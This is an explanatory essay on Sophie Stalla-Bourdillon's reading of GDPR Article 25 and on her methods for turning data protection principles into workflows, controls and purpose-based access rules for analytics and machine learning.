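# Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon on data protection by design and legal engineering

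## Who is Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, and how does she read Article 25?

Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon is a professor of information technology law who specialises in data protection, the law on how organisations may collect and use information about people. She held the chair in IT law and data governance at Southampton until 2022 and is still a visiting professor there, according to the University of Southampton. Alongside her academic work, she spent six years at Immuta, a data-governance company, where she led a team of "legal engineers", people with legal expertise who turn legal requirements on data into software rules. In 2023 she became co-director of the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. By April 2026 she was a research leader in that university's Law, Science, Technology & Society group, and the European Commission's *Protect our children. Also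 online* (2026) lists her under that title as a member of an expert panel on child safety.

Stalla-Bourdillon's work on data protection by design starts from Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 25 May 2018.

### The duty in Article 25

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor processes the data on the controller's behalf. For example, a shop that keeps customers' addresses to deliver goods is a controller, and the cloud company that stores the addresses on the shop's instructions is a processor.

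Article 5 contains seven principles for all processing of personal data:

1. Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs one of six legal bases (consent is one), must treat people fairly and must be open with them about the processing.
2. Purpose limitation: the controller collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes.
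3. Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purposes require.
4. Accuracy: the data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date.
5. Storage limitation: the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require, with some exceptions for archives, research and statistics.
6. Integrity and confidentiality: the controller must protect the data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
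7. Accountability: the controller is responsible for complying with the other six and must be able to demonstrate that it does.

Article 25(1) requires controllers to adopt technical and organisational measures that implement these principles effectively, both when they decide how to process the data and throughout the processing. In choosing measures, they must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people. The article gives one example, pseudonymisation, which means altering data so that nobody can tie them to a person without additional information kept separately.

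Other measures can be quite simple. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, counts basic staff training among them. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) give the example of a company that holds data to run a membership scheme. The company first writes a procedure for employees to delete old records by hand, which is an organisational measure. It then replaces this with a system that deletes the records automatically at regular intervals, which is a technical measure.

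Article 25(2) adds data protection by default. Before anyone changes a setting, the controller may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. The limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. On the EDPB's reading, a company that buys off-the-shelf software must therefore switch off any function that lacks a legal basis or does not fit the company's purposes. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, the Oslo law professor Lee Bygrave (2017) observes that this second duty lacks the first duty's list of qualifications, and sums it up as keeping data "lean and locked up".

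A breach of Article 25 can bring a fine of up to EUR 10 million or, for a company, 2% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. These limits are doubled for breaches of the Article 5 principles.

The 2008 case *I v Finland*, which Bygrave discusses, shows what a duty about design adds to a right to compensation. A woman with HIV suspected that unauthorised people had read her records at a public hospital. The hospital kept no full log of who had consulted them, so she could not prove it. Finnish law offered compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the European Court of Human Rights held that compensation was not enough and that the state owed her "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place.

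The idea behind Article 25 is older than the GDPR. Stalla-Bourdillon, Rossi and Zanfir-Fortuna (2019), in *Data Protection by Process*, trace it to a recital of the 1995 Data Protection Directive and to "privacy by design", an approach that the Canadian privacy regulator Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s and set out in seven foundational principles. According to Dewitte (2023), in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, software engineers had been working on the problem since the early 1980s, when the cryptographer David Chaum published designs for anonymous email and untraceable payments. There were also binding laws of this kind before the GDPR, but Stalla-Bourdillon considers the GDPR new because it created a free-standing legal duty with a fine for breaching it.

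Cavoukian presented her principles as going well beyond what the law demanded. Bygrave thinks they are closer to Article 25 than that suggests, because Cavoukian was probably comparing them with weaker norms, such as those in US law. The GDPR's norms are stricter, so a duty tied to them may require about as much as she wanted.

### Article 25 as the "backbone" of the GDPR

In *Data Protection by Process*, a white paper for Immuta and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Stalla-Bourdillon and her co-authors call data protection by design "the backbone of the GDPR". They argue that a controller that complies with Article 25 should thereby comply with the principles in Article 5 and be able to honour the rights in Articles 12 to 22, which include the rights to see, correct, delete and move one's data and to object to its use. Elsewhere, Stalla-Bourdillon adds that complying with Article 5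 implicitly means meeting other provisions, such as the duties to keep records of processing (Article 30) and to keep processing secure (Article 32).

The paper divides the duty into five components. First, the controller has a positive obligation to act in advance, using organisational measures as well as technical ones. Second, the measures must aim to meet all the GDPR's requirements. Third, they must be effective. Fourth, the controller chooses them according to risk, cost and the other factors in Article 25(1). Fifth, the controller must have the measures in place before processing starts and maintain them while it continues.

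Part of the backbone claim is true by definition. If Article 25 requires measures that implement the principles effectively, then a controller whose measures fail to do so has not complied. But the fourth component raises a difficulty, because Article 25(1) lets the controller consider cost and the state of the art, while Article 5 has no such allowance. A controller could perhaps adopt every measure that was "appropriate" at a reasonable price, satisfy Article 25, and still keep more data than its purpose required.

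The EDPB's guidelines close most of this gap. In the EDPB's view, a controller may consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but cost never justifies having no effective measures. Whichever measures the controller chooses, the processing must not violate the principles, "independent of cost". The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on this interpretation a controller that complies with Article 25 also complies with Article 5.

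The American law professor Ari Waldman draws the opposite conclusion from the same feature of the article. In a passage that Dewitte quotes, Waldman dismisses the duty as a "catch-all provision" with no distinct content. He and Stalla-Bourdillon agree, in effect, that Article 25(1) takes its content from the rest of the regulation. Whether that makes it a backbone or a provision that adds nothing depends on whether anyone can turn that content into steps a project team can carry out.

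### From principles to a workflow

Methods for designing privacy into systems already existed, and in 2019 Stalla-Bourdillon explained why two of the best known would not do for a compliance team. LINDDUN is a method of threat modelling. Its users draw a diagram of how data move through a system, made up of entities, data stores, data flows and processes, and then look for threats to each part under seven headings:

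- linkability
- identifiability
- non-repudiation (a person cannot plausibly deny having done something)
- detectability
- information disclosure
- content unawareness
- non-compliance with policy and consent

She objected that these headings do not match Article 5. Accuracy, for instance, has no heading of its own. LINDDUN is also highly technical and mainly for developers.

The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman divides privacy design strategies into those about the data and those about the process around it, and his work influenced the EU's cybersecurity agency. Stalla-Bourdillon doubted that the strategies cover every principle in Article 5, and again saw them as guidance for developers that gives a controller no way to demonstrate compliance. The second criticism is a little unfair, since one of Hoepman's eight strategies is called "demonstrate". Her criticism of their coverage is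 stronger, because a controller that must prove compliance with each principle needs its evidence organized by principle.

She preferred the Standard Data Protection Model, drawn up by Germany's federal and state data protection commissioners, which treats the principles as goals and matches technical and organisational measures to each. She found it relatively clear and thought its starting point correct, because the GDPR contains no exhaustive list of measures for any principle and the right choice depends on context. She added that the controller must still fit the strength of each measure to the risk.

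She and her co-authors also took "intervenability" from the German model. It means people's ability to step in and exercise their rights over their data. Article 25(1) requires controllers to protect the rights of data subjects, but none of the seven principles in Article 5 is specifically about those rights, so a workflow built from Article 5 alone would have no step for them. The EDPB instead goes through the Article 5 principles one by one, then reminds controllers to protect people's rights where the principles do not already do so.

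The 2019 workflow has ten steps, which the authors call nodes. Nine come from the seven principles, because the authors split the first principle into its three parts, and the tenth is intervenability. They wrote the workflow for teams that build machine-learning models, which find patterns in data to support or predict decisions. In 2020 Stalla-Bourdillon and four other co-authors published an eight-node version for organisations that share data with one another.

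| 2019 node | Principle | What the team does | Place in the 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose limitation | State the purpose when defining the model's objectives, assumptions and limitations | 1 |
| 2 | Lawfulness | Identify the legal basis | 2 |
| 3 | Data minimisation | Fit the amount of data to the purpose and the phase of training | 3 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Check that the data are accurate | 5 |
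| 5 | Fairness | Assess fairness, given the model's assumptions and limitations, the quality of the training data and the effect of decisions on people | 6 |
| 6 | Storage limitation | Set a retention period for the training data and a timeframe for the project | 4 |
| 7 | Integrity and confidentiality | Keep data intact and available; prevent unauthorised disclosure of the training data, the model or its outputs | 7 |
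| 8 | Transparency | Make the processing transparent and describe it in language that means something to data subjects | 8, with accountability |
| 9 | Intervenability | Build ways to interact with data subjects, such as an interface | None |
| 10 | Accountability | Monitor and audit the use of data, from acquiring the training data to using the model | 8, with transparency |

Purpose, which is second in Article 5, comes first in both versions. The GDPR's wording supports this change because it defines minimisation, accuracy and storage limitation by reference to the purposes of the processing. Nobody can decide how much data is too much, or how long is too long to keep it, before settling what it is for. The legal basis also depends on the purpose.

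The omission of intervenability from the eight-node version is harder to justify. None of its steps covers how a person will get access to data or have them deleted, which was the reason for the ninth node in 2019. The shorter list may be the older one, since a draft of the 2020 text was already available for a conference in 2019. Anyone who adopts it would do better to restore the missing step.

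### Too vague, and aimed at too few?

In 2017, before the GDPR applied and before the EDPB issued its guidelines, Bygrave found the language of Article 25 vague and complex, and authoritative guidance on how to follow it scarce. He expected regulators to struggle to impose stiff penalties for breaching such a general duty. He also expected that the engineers who make the design decisions would not understand it, because the wording works as a kind of encryption for people without legal training.

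Stalla-Bourdillon's reading helps engineers more than regulators. A team can list and assign tasks such as "identify the legal basis" and "set a retention period", and can see when it has skipped one. Regulators benefit a little too, because they can easily establish that a purpose or retention period is missing. But the workflow does not specify how well the team must perform each step. "Assess fairness" is as open to interpretation as anything in Article 25, and Stalla-Bourdillon and her colleagues concede that there is no consensus on what fairness means.

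The EDPB also takes the view that Article 25 does not require any specific measure. The controller chooses its own measures and must then show that they work, either with indicators, such as a fall in complaints or quicker replies to people who exercise their rights, or by giving the reasons for its assessment. Despite his criticism, Bygrave takes a similar position. He thinks it unreasonable to expect detailed instructions from the article, calls it a "conversation-starter", and says that others must work out the detail. Stalla-Bourdillon's workflow tries to do this, so the vagueness he criticises is a reason for her project as well as an objection to it.

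The complaint about scope, that Article 25 binds only controllers, is more damaging. The European Parliament wanted to bind processors too, but the final text followed the Commission and Council drafts, which did not. Companies that make software and devices are mentioned only in recital 78, part of the GDPR's preamble, which states that they "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Yet these companies make many of the decisions that matter, and standards bodies make others even earlier. Bygrave gives the examples of the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, whose basic internet standards affect the processing of huge amounts of personal data but which hardly count as controllers. He also sees a problem of timing, because the duty begins when a controller decides on its means of processing, and by then the manufacturer may have finished designing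 the device.

Stalla-Bourdillon and her co-authors mention this criticism but do not discuss it further. The best available answer comes from the EDPB and relies on controllers' purchasing decisions. Controllers are responsible for what their processors do and must review it regularly. They should not choose suppliers whose systems do not help them comply, and they may not use an old system for personal data if it cannot meet the requirements. The EDPB calls processors and producers "key enablers" and wants controllers' contracts to require suppliers to report changes in the state of the art.

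This puts pressure on suppliers only to the extent that their customers have bargaining power. Bygrave doubted that controllers had enough market power to get better products made, and saw no strong competitive market in such products. A small clinic that rents its records system from a large software company can ask for automatic deletion or more detailed access logs. If the company and its rivals refuse, the clinic must find another way to comply or stop using the system. The supplier may have its own security duties as a processor, but its refusal does not breach Article 25.

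## How does she turn legal principles into controls for analytics and machine learning?

The ten-step workflow lists what a team must deal with, but an engineer who reads "fit the amount of data to the purpose" still does not know what to delete. To fill this gap, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues apply an engineering technique, failure modes and effects analysis, to the data protection principles in *Data Protection by Process*. The technique involves listing the ways a system can fail, estimating the frequency and impact of each, and deciding what to do about them. Keeping records for too long, for example, counts as a system failure. They meant the paper as a first attempt, and the Future of Privacy Forum introduced it as a working paper and invited comments in *New White Paper Provides Guidance on Embedding Data Protection Principles*.

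### From hazards to failure modes

The method starts from hazards, which are legal but inherently risky activities. EU regulators publish criteria for them, and a project that meets two of the criteria will probably need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people. Machine learning tends to meet two because it uses new technology and combines datasets. The method therefore treats building a model as a hazard in every case, and the next step is to work out which safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

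A failure mode is one way in which a hazard turns into harm. A team that combines datasets might process inaccurate data, collect too much, infer something sensitive about a person or let the wrong people see the result. The principles in Article 5 help to generate the list, since each one suggests something that could go wrong. The authors want a separate list for each of five stages in a model's life, and they offer a starting set:

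| Stage | Some of the failure modes |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the project's objectives | Wrong purpose, legal basis or assumptions; a team without the right skills |
| 2. Acquire and explore data | Too much or irrelevant data; inaccurate data; sensitive data with the wrong classification |
| 3. Develop and test the model | Overfitting; a biased model; no adjustment of the amount of training data over time |
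| 4. Deploy the model | Undetected coding errors; no version control when the model changes |
| 5. Use the model | Conditions that have drifted away from the training data; reliance on low-confidence outputs; attacks that recover training data |

The list of failures includes poor access control from the second stage onwards and inadequate documentation in the first four stages.

Many of these failures can happen without an attacker. Overfitting, for example, means that a model memorises its training data instead of learning a general pattern. In the authors' example, a model of house prices should learn that homes in Camden typically cost £950,000, but it learns that the home at 123 Allcroft Road costs £2,000,000, which is a fact about one household.

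The authors distinguish three kinds of harm. Informational harm occurs when training data leak, behavioural harm when someone manipulates what the model does, and collective harm when the model's predictions hurt people, whether or not their data were used to train it. Deleting records does little to reduce collective harm, and a team that thinks only about leaks will miss it.

Once the team has matched controls to every failure mode, it estimates the residual risk by reassessing how likely each failure is, how easily someone would detect it, and how severe the harm would be. The paper contains no scale, but engineers who use the original technique often score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Suppose a team gives a leak of home addresses 6 for likelihood, 5 for difficulty of detection and 8 for severity, which makes 240. If masking most of the addresses cuts the likelihood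 to 2, the score falls to 80. These scores are less exact than they look, because nobody can reliably put a number on how distressing a leak would be. They are more useful for ranking problems than for deciding that a risk is acceptable.

### Four types of control

The authors sort controls into four types, following the literature on internal controls in business. Directive controls set out what people must do, through training, supervision and documentation. Preventive controls stop a failure before it happens. Detective controls reveal a failure, for example through logs of who used the data or methods for interpreting how a model reaches its outputs. Corrective controls, such as complaint procedures and plans for handling a breach, limit the damage afterwards.

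To guard against unauthorised access to training data, for example, a team could write a rule about who may read the data (directive), have software refuse everyone else (preventive), log each access (detective) and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it (corrective).

They also divide controls into system controls, which execute automatically, and process controls, which set out who does what and how. They consider preventive controls the most powerful in principle because these are self-executing, but insist that process controls always accompany system controls. Access software can check whether a user is on the approved list, but not whether the list is right or whether anyone should be doing the analysis at all. Some technical protections are also weaker than they appear. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and shares only model updates, so the raw data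 never move, but an attacker may still be able to infer some of the data from the finished model.

Each control therefore needs someone assigned to run it. In *Privacy by Design*, an earlier white paper for Immuta, Stalla-Bourdillon (2019) assigns these jobs with a RACI matrix, a common project management tool. The letters stand for responsible (performs the task), accountable (owns the risk and supervises), consulted (gives feedback during the work) and informed (hears about it afterwards). Her example for a data science project has nine tasks and five roles, with exactly one role accountable for each task.

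The business owner is accountable for tailoring data to the purpose. The data user and the IT department are responsible for the task, compliance staff are consulted, and the administrator of the data source is informed. The data user identifies the relevant data, and software then masks or withholds the rest.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the data user decides what is relevant and usually has reasons to ask for more, while compliance staff can only comment. Limiting the data therefore depends on a business owner who is willing to refuse, and that person normally wants the project to succeed too. The matrix is only one example, and an organisation could instead require compliance staff to approve the release of data.

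### Data minimisation, worked through

Data minimisation is the paper's most complete example. The paper identifies three failure modes and applies them to a person who has agreed to let her data be used to route traffic.

| Failure mode | Control | In the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary attributes: fields unrelated to what the model predicts, which it may memorise | Suppress or remove the fields | Keep only the metadata that matter for routing |
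| Oversized training set: many more records than the model needs for its performance to settle | Reduce the sample, while keeping small groups well represented | Once the records capture traffic to the minute, stop collecting or keep a minimal representative sample |
| Outdated records: older data that may no longer help with prediction | Suppress or remove old records | Drop data on traffic patterns that have since changed |

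Removing attributes also makes a record harder to link to other records about the same person. A controller with several purposes may hold more data than any one of them requires, but no more than they require together. The authors want the controller to apply the principle separately to each purpose.

The table is based on the argument that each new batch of data from a stable population improves a model less than the one before, while the data's value to the person they describe does not fall in the same way. In the paper's example, Mike's DNA sequence is always worth the same to him, but it would be worth more to a new research programme with hardly any data than to an old one with plenty. Every extra record still adds to the harm a breach could do, so at some point that added harm outweighs the improvement to the model.

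What counts as enough data changes during training, so Stalla-Bourdillon and her co-authors think a team should adjust the strength of its protections as the model develops. They criticise existing impact assessments for working from a fixed list of requirements.

The argument works for a stable population, but traffic patterns change, which is why the third failure mode exists. If they keep changing, the controller must keep collecting new data as it deletes the old, so the amount stored stops growing but collection never ends. The legal test also differs from the economic one. Under the GDPR, the test is what the purpose requires. A company that weighs the benefit of a record against its own liability will leave out most of the harm to Mike, unless a regulator or a court is likely to make it pay.

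### Adding noise

Deleting data reduces what a model can leak, but the remaining records may still be at risk. In a model inversion attack, someone uses the model to infer facts about the people in its training data. One defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. In the standard definition, a training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

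Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, which is a much weaker guarantee. Developers lower ε by adding more random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

The paper's procedure for finding a balance has four steps:

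1. Build a version of the model without differential privacy, and do not release it.
2. Record how well it performs, then throw it away.
3. Build further versions with more and more noise, until performance falls to the minimum acceptable level or the privacy loss falls to the maximum acceptable level.
4. Release the model if the privacy loss is acceptable.

The last step matters because a team could hit its performance limit while ε is still far too high, in which case it should not release the model. The authors suggest no value for either limit, so two teams could follow the procedure correctly and give people very different protection. The procedure also does not account for a smaller leak. The team chooses the noise level by looking at several models trained on the same people's data, and that choice can reveal a little about them.

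### Fairness has no agreed definition

A team can at least recognise a needless column or an old record. With fairness, it has to decide what failure means before it can look for any. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues provisionally take fairness to mean that a model should not favour or harm people without a legitimate justification, and then list three formal definitions:

- Statistical parity: acceptance rates are nearly equal inside and outside a protected group.
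- Conditional independence: people with the same true outcome receive the same predicted score, whichever group they belong to.
- Sufficiency: once the score is known, group membership gives no further information about the outcome.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those people. It satisfies conditional independence and sufficiency but fails statistical parity, because it approves twice as many people from the first group. If the bank instead approves 45 from each group, it achieves parity by refusing 15 people who would have repaid and lending to 15 who will not. Whether the model or the control that adjusts it succeeds therefore depends on the definition used.

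The paper lists five sources of bias and a technical control for each. One source is skewed data. Heavily policed areas produce more crime reports, so a model trained on those reports may send them even more police. The suggested control filters the training data to counteract this loop. Another source is proxies, which are features such as postcode that correlate with group membership. The control alters the inputs slightly until nobody can predict the group from them. But to check that this has worked, the team needs to know who belongs to which group, and this is often sensitive information that data minimisation would require the team to remove.

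Stalla-Bourdillon and her co-authors accept that there is no general solution. They want teams to state their assumptions about fairness and the limits of those assumptions, and they warn that algorithms for removing bias can have perverse effects. They also see unexplored potential in corrective controls, such as deciding not to use a model in ways that disadvantage people who are already at high risk. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the most contested choice to whoever runs the project.

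### Are machine learning and minimisation compatible?

The paper's central claim is that machine learning can comply with data minimisation, a principle critics have called outdated. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Biega and the law professor Finck examined the same dispute for systems that profile people, personalise services or make decisions. They agreed that these systems could use much less data than they do.

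They cite a 2008 study in which extra information about users brought smaller and smaller improvements to personalised search, and later work that found similar trends in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. Developers already discard unhelpful features or select the most informative examples to improve models or save money, and these techniques also reduce the amount of data they use.

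It is hard for a controller to show that it holds only the minimum data. Biega and Finck found no method for measuring which pieces of information about one person a personalised service needs. The data needed also depends on the algorithm. A complex model needs more, so a company might justify collecting more data by choosing a more complex model. It could even design its collection so that every item appears necessary, although a smaller set would have worked as well.

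Purpose is another weak point, because the legal test of necessity depends on it. An online shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products is collecting irrelevant data, unless it says that it bases its recommendations on astrology. Biega and Finck think the necessity requirement would still limit such a shop somewhat. But they doubt that the duty to specify a purpose restricts much by itself, since a skilled lawyer can describe almost any legitimate purpose precisely enough to satisfy it.

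They also found that data minimisation can conflict with fairness and accuracy. Removing data may hardly affect average performance but make the service noticeably worse for particular people or groups. The GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, which Biega and Finck take to mean that more data is sometimes needed, for instance about groups that a training set under-represents. The 2019 table already includes a partial safeguard, which is to protect small groups when reducing a sample. It doesn't cover individuals whose unusual tastes or symptoms are lost when records are deleted.

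The compatibility claim therefore holds in a limited form. A team can use Stalla-Bourdillon's method to find obviously excessive data and document the reason for removing it, but not to establish that the remaining data is the minimum necessary. Nobody else had a method that could establish this at the time.

### What has changed for large models

The techniques of 2019 suit a table of records with labelled columns. Developers train large language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where a person's name or illness may appear in any sentence. *Personal data management in AI systems in practice*, a training text on an EU website, illustrates the difference. An engineer can delete the column of names from a table, but software must first recognise the names in free text, and removing them does not guarantee anonymity. Filtering can also introduce bias if it removes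 some groups more than others.

The law has also become more specific. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered questions from the Irish regulator about AI models. The board called data protection by design "an essential safeguard" that regulators should assess when organisations develop and deploy models, although it did not analyse Article 25 in that opinion.

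The EDPB concludes that a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, may retain personal data even if nobody designed the model to reproduce that data. A developer can treat the model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training set. If a model fails this test, the EDPB considers that it contains personal data, so the GDPR continues to apply to it after training. In 2019, Stalla-Bourdillon and her co-authors mainly treated the model as something through which data might leak.

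Many of the measures the EDPB wants regulators to examine resemble those in the 2019 paper. They include the choice of sources, the filtering of irrelevant data, methods that reduce overfitting, differential privacy and limits on outputs. But the EDPB expects more evidence. It wants developers who do not use anonymous or pseudonymised data to explain why. It also expects them to test the model against known attacks, including inversion and attempts to discover whether a person was in the training set, and to record who ran the tests, how and with what results. Passing these tests shows resistance only to the attacks tested. The board also accepts that a model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use.

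On minimisation, the EDPB's opinion adds a question to answer before using the 2019 table. Stalla-Bourdillon's method is to work out how many records a model needs. Where a company relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, the EDPB first asks whether a model without personal data would achieve the purpose. If it would, the processing is unnecessary. The board still allows developers to use personal data to avoid bias if they state this purpose clearly and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be effective.

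Some of the older controls are harder to use with large models. A small team can build a baseline model, discard it and try several levels of noise, but for a large language model, every attempt could require another expensive training run. Deletion poses a similar problem because completely removing one person's data often meant retraining the model from scratch, as Biega and Finck noted in 2021.

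In July 2026 the EDPB addressed the collection of training data in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which recommend controls for private companies that gather data from websites or hire others to do so. Before collecting data, a company could consider synthetic data, define precise criteria, and exclude websites that object to scraping or that typically contain certain kinds of data. Afterwards it could filter the data, or replace, pseudonymise or anonymise some of it. The guidelines were a draft, open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping*.

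Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the draft for stating openly that a company may not know what data it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it. But it objects that the board does not always adjust its requirements to match. Both facts also cause problems for the failure-mode method. A team cannot list an unnecessary attribute that it does not know it has, and deleting the data, the usual corrective control, may not remove it from the model. Choosing sources and filtering data before training therefore matter much more than they did in 2019.

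Regulators have also begun to intervene at that point. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, holds voluntary discussions with them before they launch AI products in Europe. It wants them to build in data protection at the earliest stage of development. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's year, gives the examples of Meta and LinkedIn, which had to add data minimisation measures and make other changes to how they use Europeans' data to train generative AI. The regulator has not yet approved either company's processing or found it compliant.

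## What does a legal engineer do, and how can software enforce a purpose?

Immuta hired legal engineers both to interpret the GDPR's data protection principles and to configure databases, work that is usually split between lawyers and engineers.

Andrew Burt, a former adviser to the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, led the team before Stalla-Bourdillon did. According to a professional profile, *Andrew Burt*, its members were lawyers with expertise in data science who automated compliance and oversight inside Immuta's platform. In a blog post for Immuta from about 2017, Burt explained that the team treated regulations as software requirements. It was breaking the GDPR down into logic that a machine could execute and planned to check how far this overlapped with Chinese and Turkish law. It also wanted a "policy builder" that would let lawyers turn legal requirements into code themselves. Burt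 did not think the idea was new and pointed to a 1989 article by a group of lawyers at Stanford.

Stalla-Bourdillon joined as senior privacy counsel and legal engineer and later led the team. According to the University of Southampton, she worked on the legal and ethical implications of analytics and AI, and on the effects of automating compliance. In an interview with her colleague Alec Gannon, she said that it is often unclear how to turn high-level guidelines into operational rules, and that data engineers "can get lost in translation". She wanted interdisciplinary teams to set the rules and decide how to enforce them.

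The job title "legal engineer" now also has a broader meaning. In *The rise of the Legal Engineer*, Chaudhry (2026) writes about making legal expertise more usable and scalable for a law firm's clients. In Stanford Law School's *Legal Engineers*, Irene Liu describes a legal engineer as someone who redesigns legal work and gets AI tools to function in practice.

### Who interprets the law inside a company?

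Immuta's 2020 white paper *Demystifying Legal Automation* explains the theory behind the job. It has no named author, but it refers to *Data Protection by Process*, which Stalla-Bourdillon co-wrote, as "our previous whitepaper".

Immuta starts from what it calls the policy-standard-rule process. The legal or compliance department writes a policy, such as "data should be anonymised as often as possible". A more specific standard then lists the available techniques. Finally, a data governance team turns the standard into rules and controls for each project. Someone interprets the law again at each step, and at the last step that person is often not a lawyer.

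A data scientist at the end of this chain might not know how to anonymise her dataset, so she asks the lawyers, who often lack the technical knowledge to help. They exchange messages until someone makes a decision, often based on mistaken technical assumptions. On her next project, she rules out anonymisation from the start. Immuta calls this a compliance anti-pattern, meaning a habitual response that usually fails to solve a recurring problem and may defeat the point of the requirement.

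Requests for data produce another anti-pattern. One request typically involves four or five parties, including the data owner and the IT department. The requester assesses the risk from scratch, and the owner then checks the request against different guidance. Immuta gives no figures on how common these anti-patterns are, though anyone who has worked in a large organisation will probably find them believable.

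Its remedy is to merge the three steps into one. Lawyers and technical experts write a rule together, the software can execute it immediately, and it can apply to many projects. Immuta calls the result an automated policy. It considers legal engineers well placed to write one because they combine legal expertise with the ability to configure the system. The method borrows three ideas from object-oriented programming, a way of organising software around reusable objects:

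- Abstraction: separate the requirements that many projects share from those specific to one project.
- Encapsulation: state briefly the essential legal and technical requirements of each project.
- Inheritance: let a new project take over assessments and controls from similar projects.

Immuta's example is a company whose analysts all get data through one shared system. The company sorts the possible failures by their source:

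| Source of failure | How often the company assesses it | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The shared system | Once, not at every request | Gives all projects the same access route |
| The data | Once for each family of projects, such as those using only de-identified data | Recognises the family and applies its controls |
| The purpose | For each project, with regular reviews | Ends the project if required documentation is missing |

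The GDPR supports some of this reuse, since Article 35 lets one impact assessment cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks. But if the experts underestimate how easily someone could re-identify masked card records, reuse repeats that mistake in every project in that family.

The automated check on purposes is the weakest of these steps, because software can detect a missing fairness assessment but not a poor one. Immuta would have the data scientist and her business sponsor write the assessment, and lawyers review it as the project goes on. Non-lawyers are therefore still the first to interpret fairness, one of the GDPR's most open-ended principles.

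Stalla-Bourdillon had sketched a suitable system, called "trusted architecture", in 2019. Its access and control layer gives everyone a standard route to the data, regardless of the database or the analysts' tools, and applies common rules across projects. A project layer adds controls for a particular project after a risk assessment. An auditing layer monitors and records what people do, so that the controller can demonstrate compliance.

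She often preferred this arrangement to sending the data to a trusted third party for analysis, because it moves the data less. She admitted that data protection by design takes a lot of resources and several kinds of expertise. The architecture was her way of spreading that effort over many projects.

### Letting a bank's lawyer see card data

Attribute-based access control grants or denies access to data based on attributes of the user, the data and the environment. A bank might use it to show card numbers only to its fraud team, and only on the bank's own network. In purpose-based access control, access is also based on the approved reason for using the data.

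Keough (2023), in *What Is Purpose-Based Access Control (PBAC)?*, gives the example of a bank's lawyer who needs card data for a fraud case. With the approval procedure from the company's product documentation, Immuta's *Why Use Purposes?*, the process would go as follows:

1. The bank's general policy hides card transactions from the lawyer, because her department does not normally need them.
2. A fraud case requires legal advice. The bank sets up a project with a list of members, a list of tables and a purpose, "fraud detection", which its legal team has already approved for use.
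3. An approver examines the members, the tables and the project's documentation, and decides whether the purpose may take effect. The software records the decision.
4. The lawyer acknowledges a statement of the purpose. The software then shows her the card data and keeps an audit log.
5. If anyone changes the members or the data sources, the project needs a new approval.
6. When the case closes, the bank withdraws the purpose and the software hides the data from her again.

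The lawyer's job and department stay the same throughout, so a rule based only on those would have to admit all the bank's lawyers or none. Attribute-based control could also handle this case, because an administrator could record "working on a fraud case" as a temporary attribute. Purpose-based control mainly adds the approval procedure and a record of why the lawyer had access. Immuta combines the two methods.

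The company recommends using purposes to create exceptions to general policies, but the purpose check then affects only the people the general policy excludes. A fraud analyst who can already see card data could use it to plan a marketing campaign without declaring a purpose. To prevent this, the bank would have to hide the data from everyone by default.

The method is older than Immuta's product. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2005 in which Byun, Bertino and Li arranged purposes in a hierarchy and authorised users for particular ones. EPAL, a language for company privacy policies published in 2003, also included purposes but relied on the application to check them.

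### What the software cannot check

Purpose limitation covers later use of data as well as its collection. Under Article 5(1)(b), data must not be "further processed in a manner that is incompatible with" the original purposes. This limit causes much of the difficulty for software. Keough attributes to the regulation a simpler sentence that omits the limit and does not appear in the text.

A more basic problem is that people can lie about their purpose. Suppose the lawyer joins the fraud project and looks up her ex-husband's spending. The bank has approved her purpose and she has acknowledged it, so the software lets her in. Immuta admits in its documentation that such a control amounts to the user agreeing not to go beyond the purpose. Her promise is a directive control and the log is a detective one. The software's only preventive control is to block people and tables outside the project.

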